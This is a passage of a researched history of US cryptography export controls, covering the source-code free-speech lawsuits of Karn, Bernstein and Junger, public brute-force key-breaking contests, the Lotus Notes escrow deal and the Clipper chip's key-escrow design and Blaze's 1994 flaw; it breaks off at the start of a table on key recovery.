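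Even if source code is speech, the government can sometimes restrict it. Courts almost always strike down rules that target ideas, but a rule that restricts speech only as a side effect of another purpose faces an easier test. That test comes from a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not restrict speech more than that interest requires. A court may also strike down a licensing system, whatever its purpose, if officials can refuse a license for almost any reason and take as long as they like to decide.

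### Karn's disk

In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but needed its permission to export a disk with the same source code. It classed the disk as a "defense article", and by June 1995 it had rejected two appeals.

Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the classification, which left only the constitutional claims. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code together with the programmers' comments in it. In a footnote, he called source code "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

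Richey applied the easier test because the government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages, not to suppress ideas. Karn replied that the controls achieved nothing, since the ciphers on his disk were either already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey refused to examine this containment argument. He held that whether the spread of encryption harmed the United States was a foreign policy judgement for the President. He added that, without the controls, foreign targets would have more products to choose from.

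Karn also argued that it was irrational to treat the book and the disk differently. But he admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort. Richey found this difference sufficient because the law required only a reasonable connection between the rule and its purpose.

After the President moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, an appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997. The Commerce Department also refused Karn, who filed an amended complaint. The government changed the rules again in January 2000, before any appeals court had ruled on his free speech claim.

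### Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that the rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into a short output from which nobody can work out the original, and software uses it for tasks such as digital signatures. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it.

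Snuffle's source code filled less than four printed pages. It left out the hash function it needed, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department nevertheless told Bernstein that he would need a licence to export the code, an academic paper about it or a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said the paper was not restricted.

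Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she became the first judge to hold that source code is speech. She reasoned that the First Amendment protects recipes and do-it-yourself manuals, which are also functional. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had ordered encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules separately. Patel struck those down in August 1997 but suspended her order while the government appealed.

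The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgement by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that someone has to compile it first. She also rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could cancel the protection of speech, noting that the Supreme Court had not begun the draft-card case by asking whether the fire kept the man warm. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license talking.

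She objected mainly to how licensing worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of immediate danger that might justify a prior restraint.

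Bernstein also gave the court evidence that the rules stopped people publishing. Officials had found that one man broke the rules by posting an encryption program online. Peter Junger, a law professor, said he had held back some of his own work for fear of breaking them. The rules deterred people who took the law seriously, but PGP remained on foreign computers.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that most people who obtain encryption source code want to use it rather than discuss it, and that the rules covered hardware as well as software but not printed articles. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work but should not be able to overturn the whole system. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

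The majority had called its holding narrow, limiting it to source code as cryptographers use it and expressing no opinion on object code. The opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would loosen the export rules, the court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never took place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel because the rules had changed.

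Bernstein continued his lawsuit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, government lawyer Anthony Coppolino assured Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. She dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, because the government was not threatening to enforce them against Bernstein. She wrote that he could return if there was "a concrete threat of enforcement". In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if officials started harassing security researchers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, lists the government as the winner.

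### Junger's programs

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, and wanted to post online some encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The Commerce Department's rules counted posting as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading the code, which most internet users could not do. In June 1997 he asked the department about five programs. It told him that four needed a licence, but he never applied for one. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained simple encryption code, without a licence.

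In *Junger v. Daley* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled for the government, though some accounts say Junger won this first round. Judge James Gwin accepted that source code can occasionally communicate ideas, but held that the First Amendment does not protect exporting it, because nearly everyone who receives the code wants it for what it does. He wrote that a recipe only instructs a cook, whereas source code "actually performs the function it describes". He also rejected Patel's reasoning that anything written in a language is speech, since insults likely to start a fight are also in a language and the First Amendment does not protect them.

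Gwin and Fletcher largely agreed about the facts. Fletcher pointed out that source code needs compiling, and Gwin pointed out that this can take a single keystroke. But Gwin focused on how most recipients use the code, while Fletcher focused on how cryptographers use it. A licensing rule for all source code affects both groups, so the outcome depended heavily on which group the judge considered typical.

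Gwin thought Junger had exaggerated how widely encryption was available abroad, and held that the government could still try to limit further distribution in any case. He relied on official testimony on these points and on the strength of different keys. According to that testimony, an attacker would need 3.6 to 5.5 hours to break a 40-bit message and 27 to 41 years for a 56-bit one. Those times imply a computer that tries roughly 55 to 85 million keys a second. One or two of Michael Wiener's DES-breaking chips could do that, and a rich government could afford tens of thousands of them. The figures were reasonable for a small attacker, but they made 56-bit encryption look far safer from a government than it was.

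Junger appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court reversed Gwin's decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In his view, code is still protected even though it also makes a computer do things, and courts should consider that function when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting the code.

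Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government had to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The evidence did not settle whether the controls met that standard, so the court sent the case back to Gwin to consider the new rules, starting with whether Junger could still challenge them.

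Under Martin's standard, the government would have had to prove that licensing published code kept encryption from the foreigners it was worried about. Richey had refused to look into this, and Gwin had largely accepted what officials said. No appeals court decided whether the controls met that standard.

### What the three cases settled

Advocacy groups often celebrate *Bernstein* as the case that established a right to publish code. The rulings actually ended up like this:

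| Ruling | Does the First Amendment protect source code? | Winner | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, trial court, 1996 | Assumed, not decided | Government | Appeals court sent the case back in 1997 |
| Bernstein, trial court, 1996–97 | Yes | Bernstein | Government replaced the rules in question |
| Junger, trial court, 1998 | No, as regards exporting it | Government | Appeals court reversed it in 2000 |
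| Bernstein, appeals court, 1999 | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Bernstein | Court withdrew it after five months |
| Junger, appeals court, 2000 | Yes | Junger, on this point | Still a precedent in four states |

Patel's rulings do not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court never heard any of the cases. The Sixth Circuit's decision is the only appeals ruling from the three cases that still counts as precedent, and it did not forbid all licensing of encryption code. Bernstein's victories may have encouraged officials to loosen the rules, but no court order in force required it.

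### Publishing source code since January 2000

The January 2000 rules gave authors most of what Karn, Bernstein and Junger had wanted. Authors only had to notify the government when they posted source code, and officials had no opportunity to refuse.

The Bureau of Export Administration required this notice only once, from the original exporter. People who downloaded and used the code did not have to report anything. The author could help foreigners work with the code and did not have to screen downloads the way Stephen Walker's company had tried to. The bureau treated code as unrestricted even if the author held the copyright. An author who charged royalties on commercial products made from the code could still post it with the same kind of notice, under a separate provision.

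Since then the government has relaxed the rules further. Under the regulation now in force, BIS's *Encryption items*, published source code is exempt and the author has to send a notice only for "non-standard cryptography". That roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

An author who does have to give notice must email BIS and a government encryption coordinator either the code's internet address or a copy of the code. If he sends the address, he has to email again only if the address changes. If he sends a copy, he must send a new one each time he changes how the encryption works.

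Section 742.15(b) requires notice only for non-standard cryptography. *Non-Standard Cryptography*, advice from the Linux Foundation, which supports large open-source projects, interprets the section in the same way. BIS's guidance is less clear. *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* says source code falls outside the rules "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", which sounds as if every author has to send one.

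Today, Karn could post the code from his disk online without telling anyone, because the ciphers are well known. Bernstein would not need permission either, but he would probably have to send an email about a new system like Snuffle.

A company that builds published code into a new product cannot assume that the product is also exempt, because BIS considers the product as a whole. A compiled program is exempt if its source code is public and the author has sent any required notice.

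The regulation still rests on President Clinton's 1996 position that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information". Authors can publish freely because the regulation allows it, but officials could amend it. If they brought back licensing, they would face the same constitutional questions, and the Sixth Circuit has since ruled that code is speech.

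### Later rulings on speech and function

Later courts have cited the Sixth Circuit's decision for the principle that code is expressive, but a court can accept that principle and still forbid publication. In 2001 the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled on DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Film studios had obtained an order barring the publisher of a hacker magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The court agreed that code is speech but upheld the order, because the copyright law behind it targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. By then, people had copied DeCSS to many other websites.

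A case about Tornado Cash was decided on a question of property rather than speech. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury said that North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to launder money. The government had used the same act to keep the encryption export rules in force after an earlier law lapsed in 1994. When Junger argued that the act did not cover encryption software, Gwin held that he had no power to review the President's decision.

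In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the Treasury had gone beyond the act. The developers had given up the ability to change or delete Tornado Cash's core programs, so nobody could stop others, including North Korean hackers, from using them. The court therefore held that nobody owned the programs and that they were not property. It also rejected the Treasury's argument that they were contracts or services, which Treasury regulations treat as property. The court reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties and that the programs were tools that ran without anyone providing a service.

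Because nobody could recall the software, the Treasury faced a legal obstacle as well as a practical one. But the ruling did not cover programs that someone can still alter, and it depended on the wording of one act, which Congress could amend.

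## Whether export controls delayed everyday encryption

Posting source code online helped people who wanted strong encryption and could compile a program. Most computer users of the 1990s had only the encryption that came with their browser, office software or operating system. American companies made most of that software, and the export rules clearly affected what they sold. It is harder to establish how much the rules delayed strong encryption for ordinary users, because few of them were asking for it.

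### What both sides said about delay

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had "had a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". They had plainly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, as the companies complained. Very few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software, so foreign products had not filled the gap. American companies also made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so restricting their products was bound to affect how many people used encryption. The council inferred this effect from the state of the market and did not measure how many people would have used encryption without the controls.

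Several opponents of export controls agreed that the controls had worked. Diffie and Landau wrote that the United States had used them for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". Banisar's *Stopping Science* (1999) said that government agencies had managed to "delay the widespread adoption of encryption for over twenty years". In January 1996 Charlie Kaufman, who worked on the office program Lotus Notes, posted a company paper that called the controls a success by one important measure: "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged".

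Opponents of the controls had their own reason to make these statements, even though they look like admissions. They wanted to show that the controls did harm, and the controls could only have done harm if they had some effect. Only people who argued that the policy was futile had a reason to deny that it had delayed anything.

The periods of forty and twenty years also overstate the effect of the export rules. Diffie and Landau themselves say that encryption was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, so for much of the forty years there was little civilian use to delay. Banisar was describing everything the NSA did, including its use of a 1951 law on secret inventions. In 1978 the agency used that law to order two patent applicants, one of whom planned to sell a $100 voice scrambler, to keep their inventions secret. It withdrew the orders after they became public. In 1982,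 a Commerce Department division that had begun to look into public cryptography lost most of its funding and closed after the NSA's director lobbied against it.

Some politicians had supported the controls because they expected a delay. At a hearing in June 1999, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Senator John Kerry said he had hoped that government policy would "retard the spread of encryption and actually shape market demand abroad". He had changed his mind because foreign products were multiplying, citing the new count of 805. But a newspaper article in the hearing record noted that the count did not show how many people used those products.

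### How the controls affected American customers

Many companies sold Americans the export version of a product to avoid the expense of having two. According to the council, most of the cost of a second version came after it was written, in manufacturing, support and maintenance, and a program that ran on 50 kinds of computer would need 100 versions. Diffie and Landau add that security has to be designed together with the features it protects, so a company that left it out to export its product could not easily add it later for customers at home.

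One way round this was to sell a program without encryption but with a socket into which customers could plug their own. The State Department and the NSA treated the socket itself as encryption, although the regulations did not mention sockets. A major software company, whose customers assembled its product from modules, told the council that it had found no sensible way to export the product with encryption. Its American customers therefore got much weaker protection than they would have had without the controls. Another firm was reluctant to divide its code into modules because a reviewer might object to a boundary that users would never see.

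Companies also included less cryptography than the rules allowed because they could not predict what officials would approve. One removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even the permitted ones that only checked a user's identity. The council thought small firms, which had no export lawyers, were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

The FBI, which did not want strong encryption to spread at home, also told the council in December 1995 that the controls might well have led Americans to buy fewer encryption products and adopt them more slowly. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, finds that American firms in the 1980s similarly had little incentive to develop strong products they could not sell abroad.

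Netscape made two versions of its browser, a boxed copy and a weaker download that most Americans used. The boxed copy could use 40-bit or 128-bit RC4, 56-bit DES or Triple DES, and chose 128-bit RC4 when it connected to an American server. The download used 40-bit keys, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 300 trillion trillion times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. Export controls had therefore weakened the encryption of Americans who used the download, even though the controls did not apply to them.

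### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Notes, which companies used to share documents and messages, was a product whose buyers did care about security. The council thought it could not have competed without encryption, even though people bought it for other features. Lotus therefore paid for a North American edition with 64-bit keys and a separate International Edition that met the export rules. By the mid-1990s foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit keys. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, told the newspaper in the Wall Street Journal's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). (IBM owned Lotus.)

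Under the deal, the International Edition released in January 1996 worked like this:

1. The program chose a random 64-bit key for each piece of data it encrypted.
2. It encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the NSA had supplied, and attached the result to the data.
3. The NSA could use its private key to recover the 24 bits, and then had to search for only the other 40.
4. Anyone else had to search for all 64.

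The receiving program refused to decrypt the data if the attachment was missing or wrong, so a user who wanted to shut out the NSA had to alter the software at both ends.

A student's $83,000 computer reached 830,000 keys a second that month. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days, and trying every 64-bit key takes about 700,000 years. A large group of volunteers set out to break a 64-bit key in a contest that opened in 1997. By October 2001, after 1,470 days of searching, they had tried only 60% of the possible keys.

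The International Edition thus protected a foreign company from criminals and competitors much better than a 40-bit product would have, but gave it no more protection from the NSA. The arrangement later caused a controversy in Sweden. Kaufman answered in 1999 that Lotus had announced it in a press release and never kept it secret, and that two North American copies did not use the NSA's key when they communicated with each other.

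Export rules did little to weaken the encryption of American Notes customers' domestic messages. Kaufman explained that the 64-bit limit on their edition came from software Lotus had licensed, not from those rules. Messages between the American and export editions used the longest key that both could handle, so an American firm's protection on its links with a foreign office depended on what Lotus could export.

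### Public demonstrations of broken keys

While companies negotiated over key lengths, researchers and hobbyists set out to show how little protection the exportable lengths gave. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists their times and speeds. The last line of the table is for a public key, which the team broke by factoring rather than by trying keys.

| Date | Key | Computers | Time |
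|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | One $83,000 graphics computer | Under 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 idle university machines | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Up to 5,000 machines | 13 days |
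| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 3 months |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours |
| August 1999 | 512-bit RSA | 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer | About 7 months |

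Many of the people involved had something to sell or wanted to defeat a policy. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption, ran most of the contests from 1997 on. *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days* (Golombek, 1996) passed on a press release from the maker of the graphics computer. The company put the cost of breaking one Netscape session at $584, while Netscape had estimated at least $10,000. The company calculated the $584 by spreading the computer's price over three years of constant use, and left out the cost of staff, electricity and programming time.

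The results were easy to check because the hidden messages came out readable. Goldberg (1997) recovered the message "This is why you should use a longer key" at the University of California, Berkeley. His paper, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, points out that students and employees at many large institutions could use as much computing power at little cost.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built its 1998 machine in less than a year to answer officials who maintained that decrypting one DES message would take months and a network of computers worth millions of dollars. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and happened to find the key after trying only a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken 4.7 days. Calculated the same way as the $584 cost of a 40-bit key in 1996, the cost of a 56-bit key in 1998 was about $1,100, although finding it took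 65,000 times as much work. Six months later, EFF (1999) reported, the same machine and a volunteer network found another DES key while testing a combined 245 billion keys a second.

The contests showed that by 1997 export-grade software gave a foreign company little protection from any capable person who took an interest in it. Breaking one message does not show that anyone could read millions of them, and none of these teams was spying on anybody. Researchers could still exploit the weak keys in 2015.

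The government had never explained why it chose 40 bits. The council looked for an analytical basis for the number and found none. It thought the limit was most likely a political compromise.

### Whether people wanted encryption

Americans could buy strong encryption as a separate product throughout these years, but few did. The council therefore did not blame export controls alone for the world's unencrypted traffic, since people might not have cared about security. It thought indifference and the controls had probably both kept use low, but it could not tell how much each contributed.

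In August 2000, months after the government had dropped most of the controls, Diffie and Landau wrote that encryption still protected only a "minuscule" fraction of the world's communications. Market analysts had been predicting a surge in demand for years. Diffie and Landau gave technical and commercial reasons for this limited use before political ones. Encryption was hard to build securely into a communications system. Buyers had to spend a lot at the start and got most of the benefit only when nearly everyone else had it too.

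The comparison with the United States is less useful because the export controls also weakened browsers and office software there. Low use of encryption by Americans therefore does not prove that foreigners would have gone without it if there had been no controls.

Low demand also made the controls more effective. If hardly any customers ask for strong encryption, a company expects few extra sales from a stronger edition for its home market, so even a modest cost is enough to make it drop the idea. Diffie and Landau thought companies would have paid for two versions if Americans had wanted security enough. Lotus did pay for two, to serve customers who wanted strong encryption. Strong encryption costs about as much to build and run as weak encryption, so without the controls most companies would not have faced this choice, and millions of people who never asked for strong encryption might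 have had it.

The council called the unexpressed wish for encryption "latent demand" and compared encryption with the fax machine. Fax machines existed for many years before they were cheap and common enough to be worth owning, and then sales grew rapidly. Encryption also becomes more useful as more people have it. A control that kept its use just below the point where rapid growth begins could have delayed that growth for much longer than the control lasted. But nobody can observe growth that did not happen, so this reasoning could support almost any estimate of the delay.

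### What surveys of websites can show

Web encryption offers the best chance to measure an effect, because anyone can connect to a site and see which ciphers and keys it accepts. The British company Netcraft has surveyed secure sites since 1996, and Eric Murray tested about 8,000 servers in 2000 and repeated the test a year later. They defined weak encryption differently, so the figures below do not form a single trend.

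| Date | Sites | Share that was weak | What counted as weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Outside the US | Over 40% | Offered only weak ciphers |
| 2000 | Murray's sample | About 25% | Used only export-grade keys and ciphers |
| March 2002 | Worldwide | About 18% | Short public key |
| March 2002 | US | 15.1% | Short public key |
| March 2002 | UK | 26.5% | Short public key |
| March 2002 | France | 41.1% | Short public key |
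| Some years later | Worldwide | About 0.2% | Could use only keys under 128 bits |

Netcraft has drawn opposite conclusions from its own data. While the controls were still in force, it found that about one in three sites run by non-American companies could use 128-bit encryption. *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* concluded that this indicated the controls had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses. However, about two in three sites could not use it, though some may never have tried. After Netcraft's 2002 survey, which Leyden (2002) also reported, *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* concluded that the American rules had noticeably slowed the use of strong encryption abroad.

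The gap between Britain and the United States in 2002 supports the later view. If British site owners had otherwise behaved like American ones, the controls would account for about 11 percentage points. But British sites may have had older software, or owners who paid less attention to security. The council had expected other countries to adopt American computing habits some years later. France had restricted encryption at home until shortly before the survey, so its figure also reflects French law. The American 15% could come from export-grade software sold at home or from neglect.

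The speed of the improvement after January 2000 does not show whether export controls had delayed everyday encryption either. In his first survey, Murray rated 38% of servers insecure, counting expired and self-signed certificates as well as weak keys. A year later, a similar but not identical test rated 23% weak and 71% strong, according to the lecture slides *So, what is used?*. However, *Changes In Deployment Of Cryptography, And Possible Causes* (2001) links the improvement to newer protocols, faster encryption hardware and the end of the controls, which all arrived at about the same time.

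Sites with weak encryption had become very rare by the time of Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*, which attributes the decline to both the relaxed export rules and practical attacks on the old ciphers. Netcraft had suggested in 2002 that the change was slow because browsers showed the same padlock whatever the strength of the encryption, so visitors had no reason to complain.

These surveys left out sites that did not encrypt at all, which were the great majority. Encryption of ordinary web pages became common only after 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of the NSA's surveillance. Free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted pages followed. By 2013, American firms had been free to export browsers with strong encryption for thirteen years, so the controls can hardly have been the main reason that most of the web was still unencrypted.

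Netscape had a 128-bit browser by early 1996, but most foreigners could not legally get it from an American company until January 2000. That is a delay of roughly four years, plus the time site owners took to replace their old keys. Some foreigners avoided the delay by using add-on products from firms such as Brokat.

### Whether the delay was worth having

The benefit of those years was intelligence, nearly all of which is still secret. The NSA has not published an account of which messages it read because of the controls or what the government did with them. Outsiders can still ask which kinds of messages the controls kept readable.

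Export controls most clearly delayed web encryption. In the late 1990s, web encryption mostly protected purchases and bank transactions, which probably interested the NSA less than the communications of foreign officials. Those communications went by email, fax and telephone, usually unencrypted, and most email users still did not encrypt their messages end to end after the controls ended. The delay that the controls most clearly caused may therefore have been the least valuable to intelligence. The opposite could be true if, without the controls, Microsoft and other large companies would have built strong email encryption into their products in the mid-1990s, but we can't test that.

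The export controls also harmed American businesses. The council heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. A 1995 government report said that losses from economic espionage could reach billions of dollars a year. Nobody knew how much of this loss encryption would have prevented, and industry's estimates of its own lost sales were just as uncertain.

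A longer delay could also have reduced the NSA's access. Export reviews gave the government detailed knowledge of how American products worked. If the controls had driven customers to foreign suppliers, the government would have known much less about the software its targets used.

The council's panel was better placed than most outsiders to weigh all this, because thirteen of its sixteen experts had security clearances. So many had worked for the government that critics expected the panel to endorse its policy. Instead, the panel concluded that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the ...". It recommended making products with DES easy to export, but did not call for an immediate end to the controls. The government followed the DES recommendation in September 1998, two months after the EFF's machine broke a DES key in 56 hours.

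## The Clipper chip, key escrow and why the United States dropped its controls

Export controls did not cover sales within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone who owned another one. It worried the government because it used DES, which would have defeated a police wiretap at the time.

Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when this happened, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA then hurriedly designed a system that investigators could unlock. Officials persuaded AT&T to use it instead of DES. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version, and it soon disappeared from the market.

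The White House announced the Clipper chip, a new encryption system, in April 1993. Officials wanted it to give the public better encryption than DES while letting police with legal authority listen to calls.

### How Clipper worked

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret-key cipher with an 80-bit key. To prevent anyone from using the cipher without the access feature, the NSA allowed it only in tamper-resistant chips and kept its design secret, though it let a small panel of outside experts examine it.

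According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history published by the think tank New America, the panel estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack by trying every key to fall to the cost of breaking DES at the time. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, which makes the search about 17 million times longer. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, it falls by that factor in 36 years.

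The access feature worked like this:

1. Each chip had a 32-bit serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares and gave one to NIST and the other to the Treasury Department.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It combined the result with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip could use to detect changes.
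4. The chip encrypted this 128-bit block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared, and sent it to the other device. The block was called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
5. The receiving chip tested the field and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
6. Investigators who had intercepted the call could open the field with the family key and read the serial number. They took the number to the two agencies, which each returned a share of the unit key.
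7. The investigators combined the shares, used the unit key to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.

Each share of the unit key was as long as the key itself and useless without the other share, so a dishonest official at one agency could not unlock anything alone. But the unit key never changed, so once investigators had it, they could decrypt any call they had recorded from that device, including calls from before they had permission to listen.

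### Blaze's forged field

In 1994 the NSA gave Blaze a prototype of a related card that used the same system to encrypt email and files. It agreed that he could publish what he found. He decided to test how the card made sure that users sent the access field.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the test was weak. The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the field contained the real session key. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values, so a block of random bits had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

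A user could generate random blocks, try each one on his own card, and send the first that passed. The recipient's chip would accept it, and Skipjack would still fully protect the message. Investigators who decrypted the block would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

The card took 38 milliseconds to test a block, so the average search of 65,536 attempts lasted about 42 minutes, and more than a third of searches would take longer. With 60 cards working at once, the average fell below 45 seconds. Blaze built a program for storing encrypted files that searched in the background, so the user hardly noticed the delay. But 42 minutes was too long to wait for a phone call to connect, and he thought phone calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence.

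If two people both wanted to avoid surveillance, the recipient's card could generate a valid field and take it back as input, so the sender didn't have to transmit one and neither person had to search for one.

NIST replied on 2 June 1994, in a statement that Ferguson (1994) reposted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST said the designers had known about the weakness. It said industry had been willing to accept a checksum only if the whole field was no longer than 128 bits, because communication lines introduce errors. The serial number and session key already took up 112 bits, which left at most 16 for the checksum. NIST added that the method did not expose anyone's conversations, as Blaze himself had said, and that the NSA had put extra safeguards in the production cards.

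Blaze had also suggested a repair that fitted within 128 bits. The field could carry only 64 of the session key's 80 bits, making room for a 32-bit checksum. Investigators would have to search for the other 16 bits. Forging a field would then take about five years on average at the speed of his card.

NIST also argued that people who wanted to avoid the police "would most likely choose simpler alternatives", such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was a reasonable defence of the checksum, but in making it NIST conceded the main objection to Clipper, that determined users could avoid escrow.

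### A voluntary scheme or a ban

Nobody outside the government had to use Clipper. Senator Patrick Leahy asked at a 1994 hearing whether any sophisticated criminal or terrorist organisation would use "the one code endorsed by the U.S. Government" when government agents held the keys. If such groups bought something else, the government would be unable to use Clipper keys against the suspects who mattered most. To prevent that, it would have to ban the alternatives. Law-abiding users would then lose access to them, but determined users could still download a program from abroad.

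Officials answered that criminals would use Clipper if it became the standard, because even terrorists have to deal with banks, suppliers and other outsiders, and the police could listen to those calls. The government hoped its own large orders would persuade other buyers to choose the same equipment.

AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the Clipper chip, and the only significant buyer was the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, so most of the phones investigators could unlock belonged to their own department. Blaze thought the market would have rejected Clipper even without its other problems, because it required special hardware when programmers could increasingly encrypt in software at almost no extra cost.

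The government did succeed in persuading AT&T to withdraw the DES phone before Clipper went on sale. This supports the argument that large vendors are easier to control than volunteers. However, the DES phone was expensive too, so few people might have bought it anyway.

Critics suspected that a ban would follow if the voluntary scheme failed. The Clinton administration repeatedly denied this, but the National Research Council noted, and officials freely admitted, that no administration can bind its successors. When it announced Clipper, the White House also rejected the idea that Americans have a right to unbreakable encryption.

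The FBI had called for a ban in 1992, and its director, Louis Freeh, later told the council that "other approaches may be necessary" if companies did not adopt escrow themselves. In June 1995 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have made it illegal to put encryption software on a network open to foreigners unless the Justice Department had been given a way to decode its output. The bill, which did not become law, would have restricted Americans too, since foreigners could reach almost any public site on the internet.

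Congress had already rejected one form of control over encryption in 1994. The law it passed that year required telephone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps, but a company had to decrypt a customer's calls only if it had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. According to Kehl and colleagues, the FBI accepted this clause under pressure from privacy groups.

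The National Research Council thought a ban on encryption without escrow would probably lead companies to stop making such products, since they couldn't sell them, and that criminals would then find them harder to get. But anyone with a special need could evade the law. They could encrypt a message with their own program before putting it through an escrowed device, and the police could detect this only by trying to decrypt everyone's escrowed traffic. They could also hide the message in a photograph, or hire a programmer, such as an unemployed scientist from the former Soviet Union, who the council thought would consider $500 a month a fortune.

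Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who advised the FBI, had suggested restricting only the sale of encryption without escrow. The council considered a version that also exempted free programs for private use. This was close to what supporters of delay wanted, because it would control the large vendors but not Zimmermann.

The restriction would still have caused trouble for people who already owned encryption products. It would have achieved little if new products worked with the old ones, and if they did not, customers might have had to run two systems at great expense. The council recommended that no law should forbid Americans to make, sell or use any form of encryption.

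### From key escrow to key recovery

After 1994 the government stopped trying to put its own chip in everyone's telephone. It offered software companies easier exports if they built access into their products:

| Date | What the government offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
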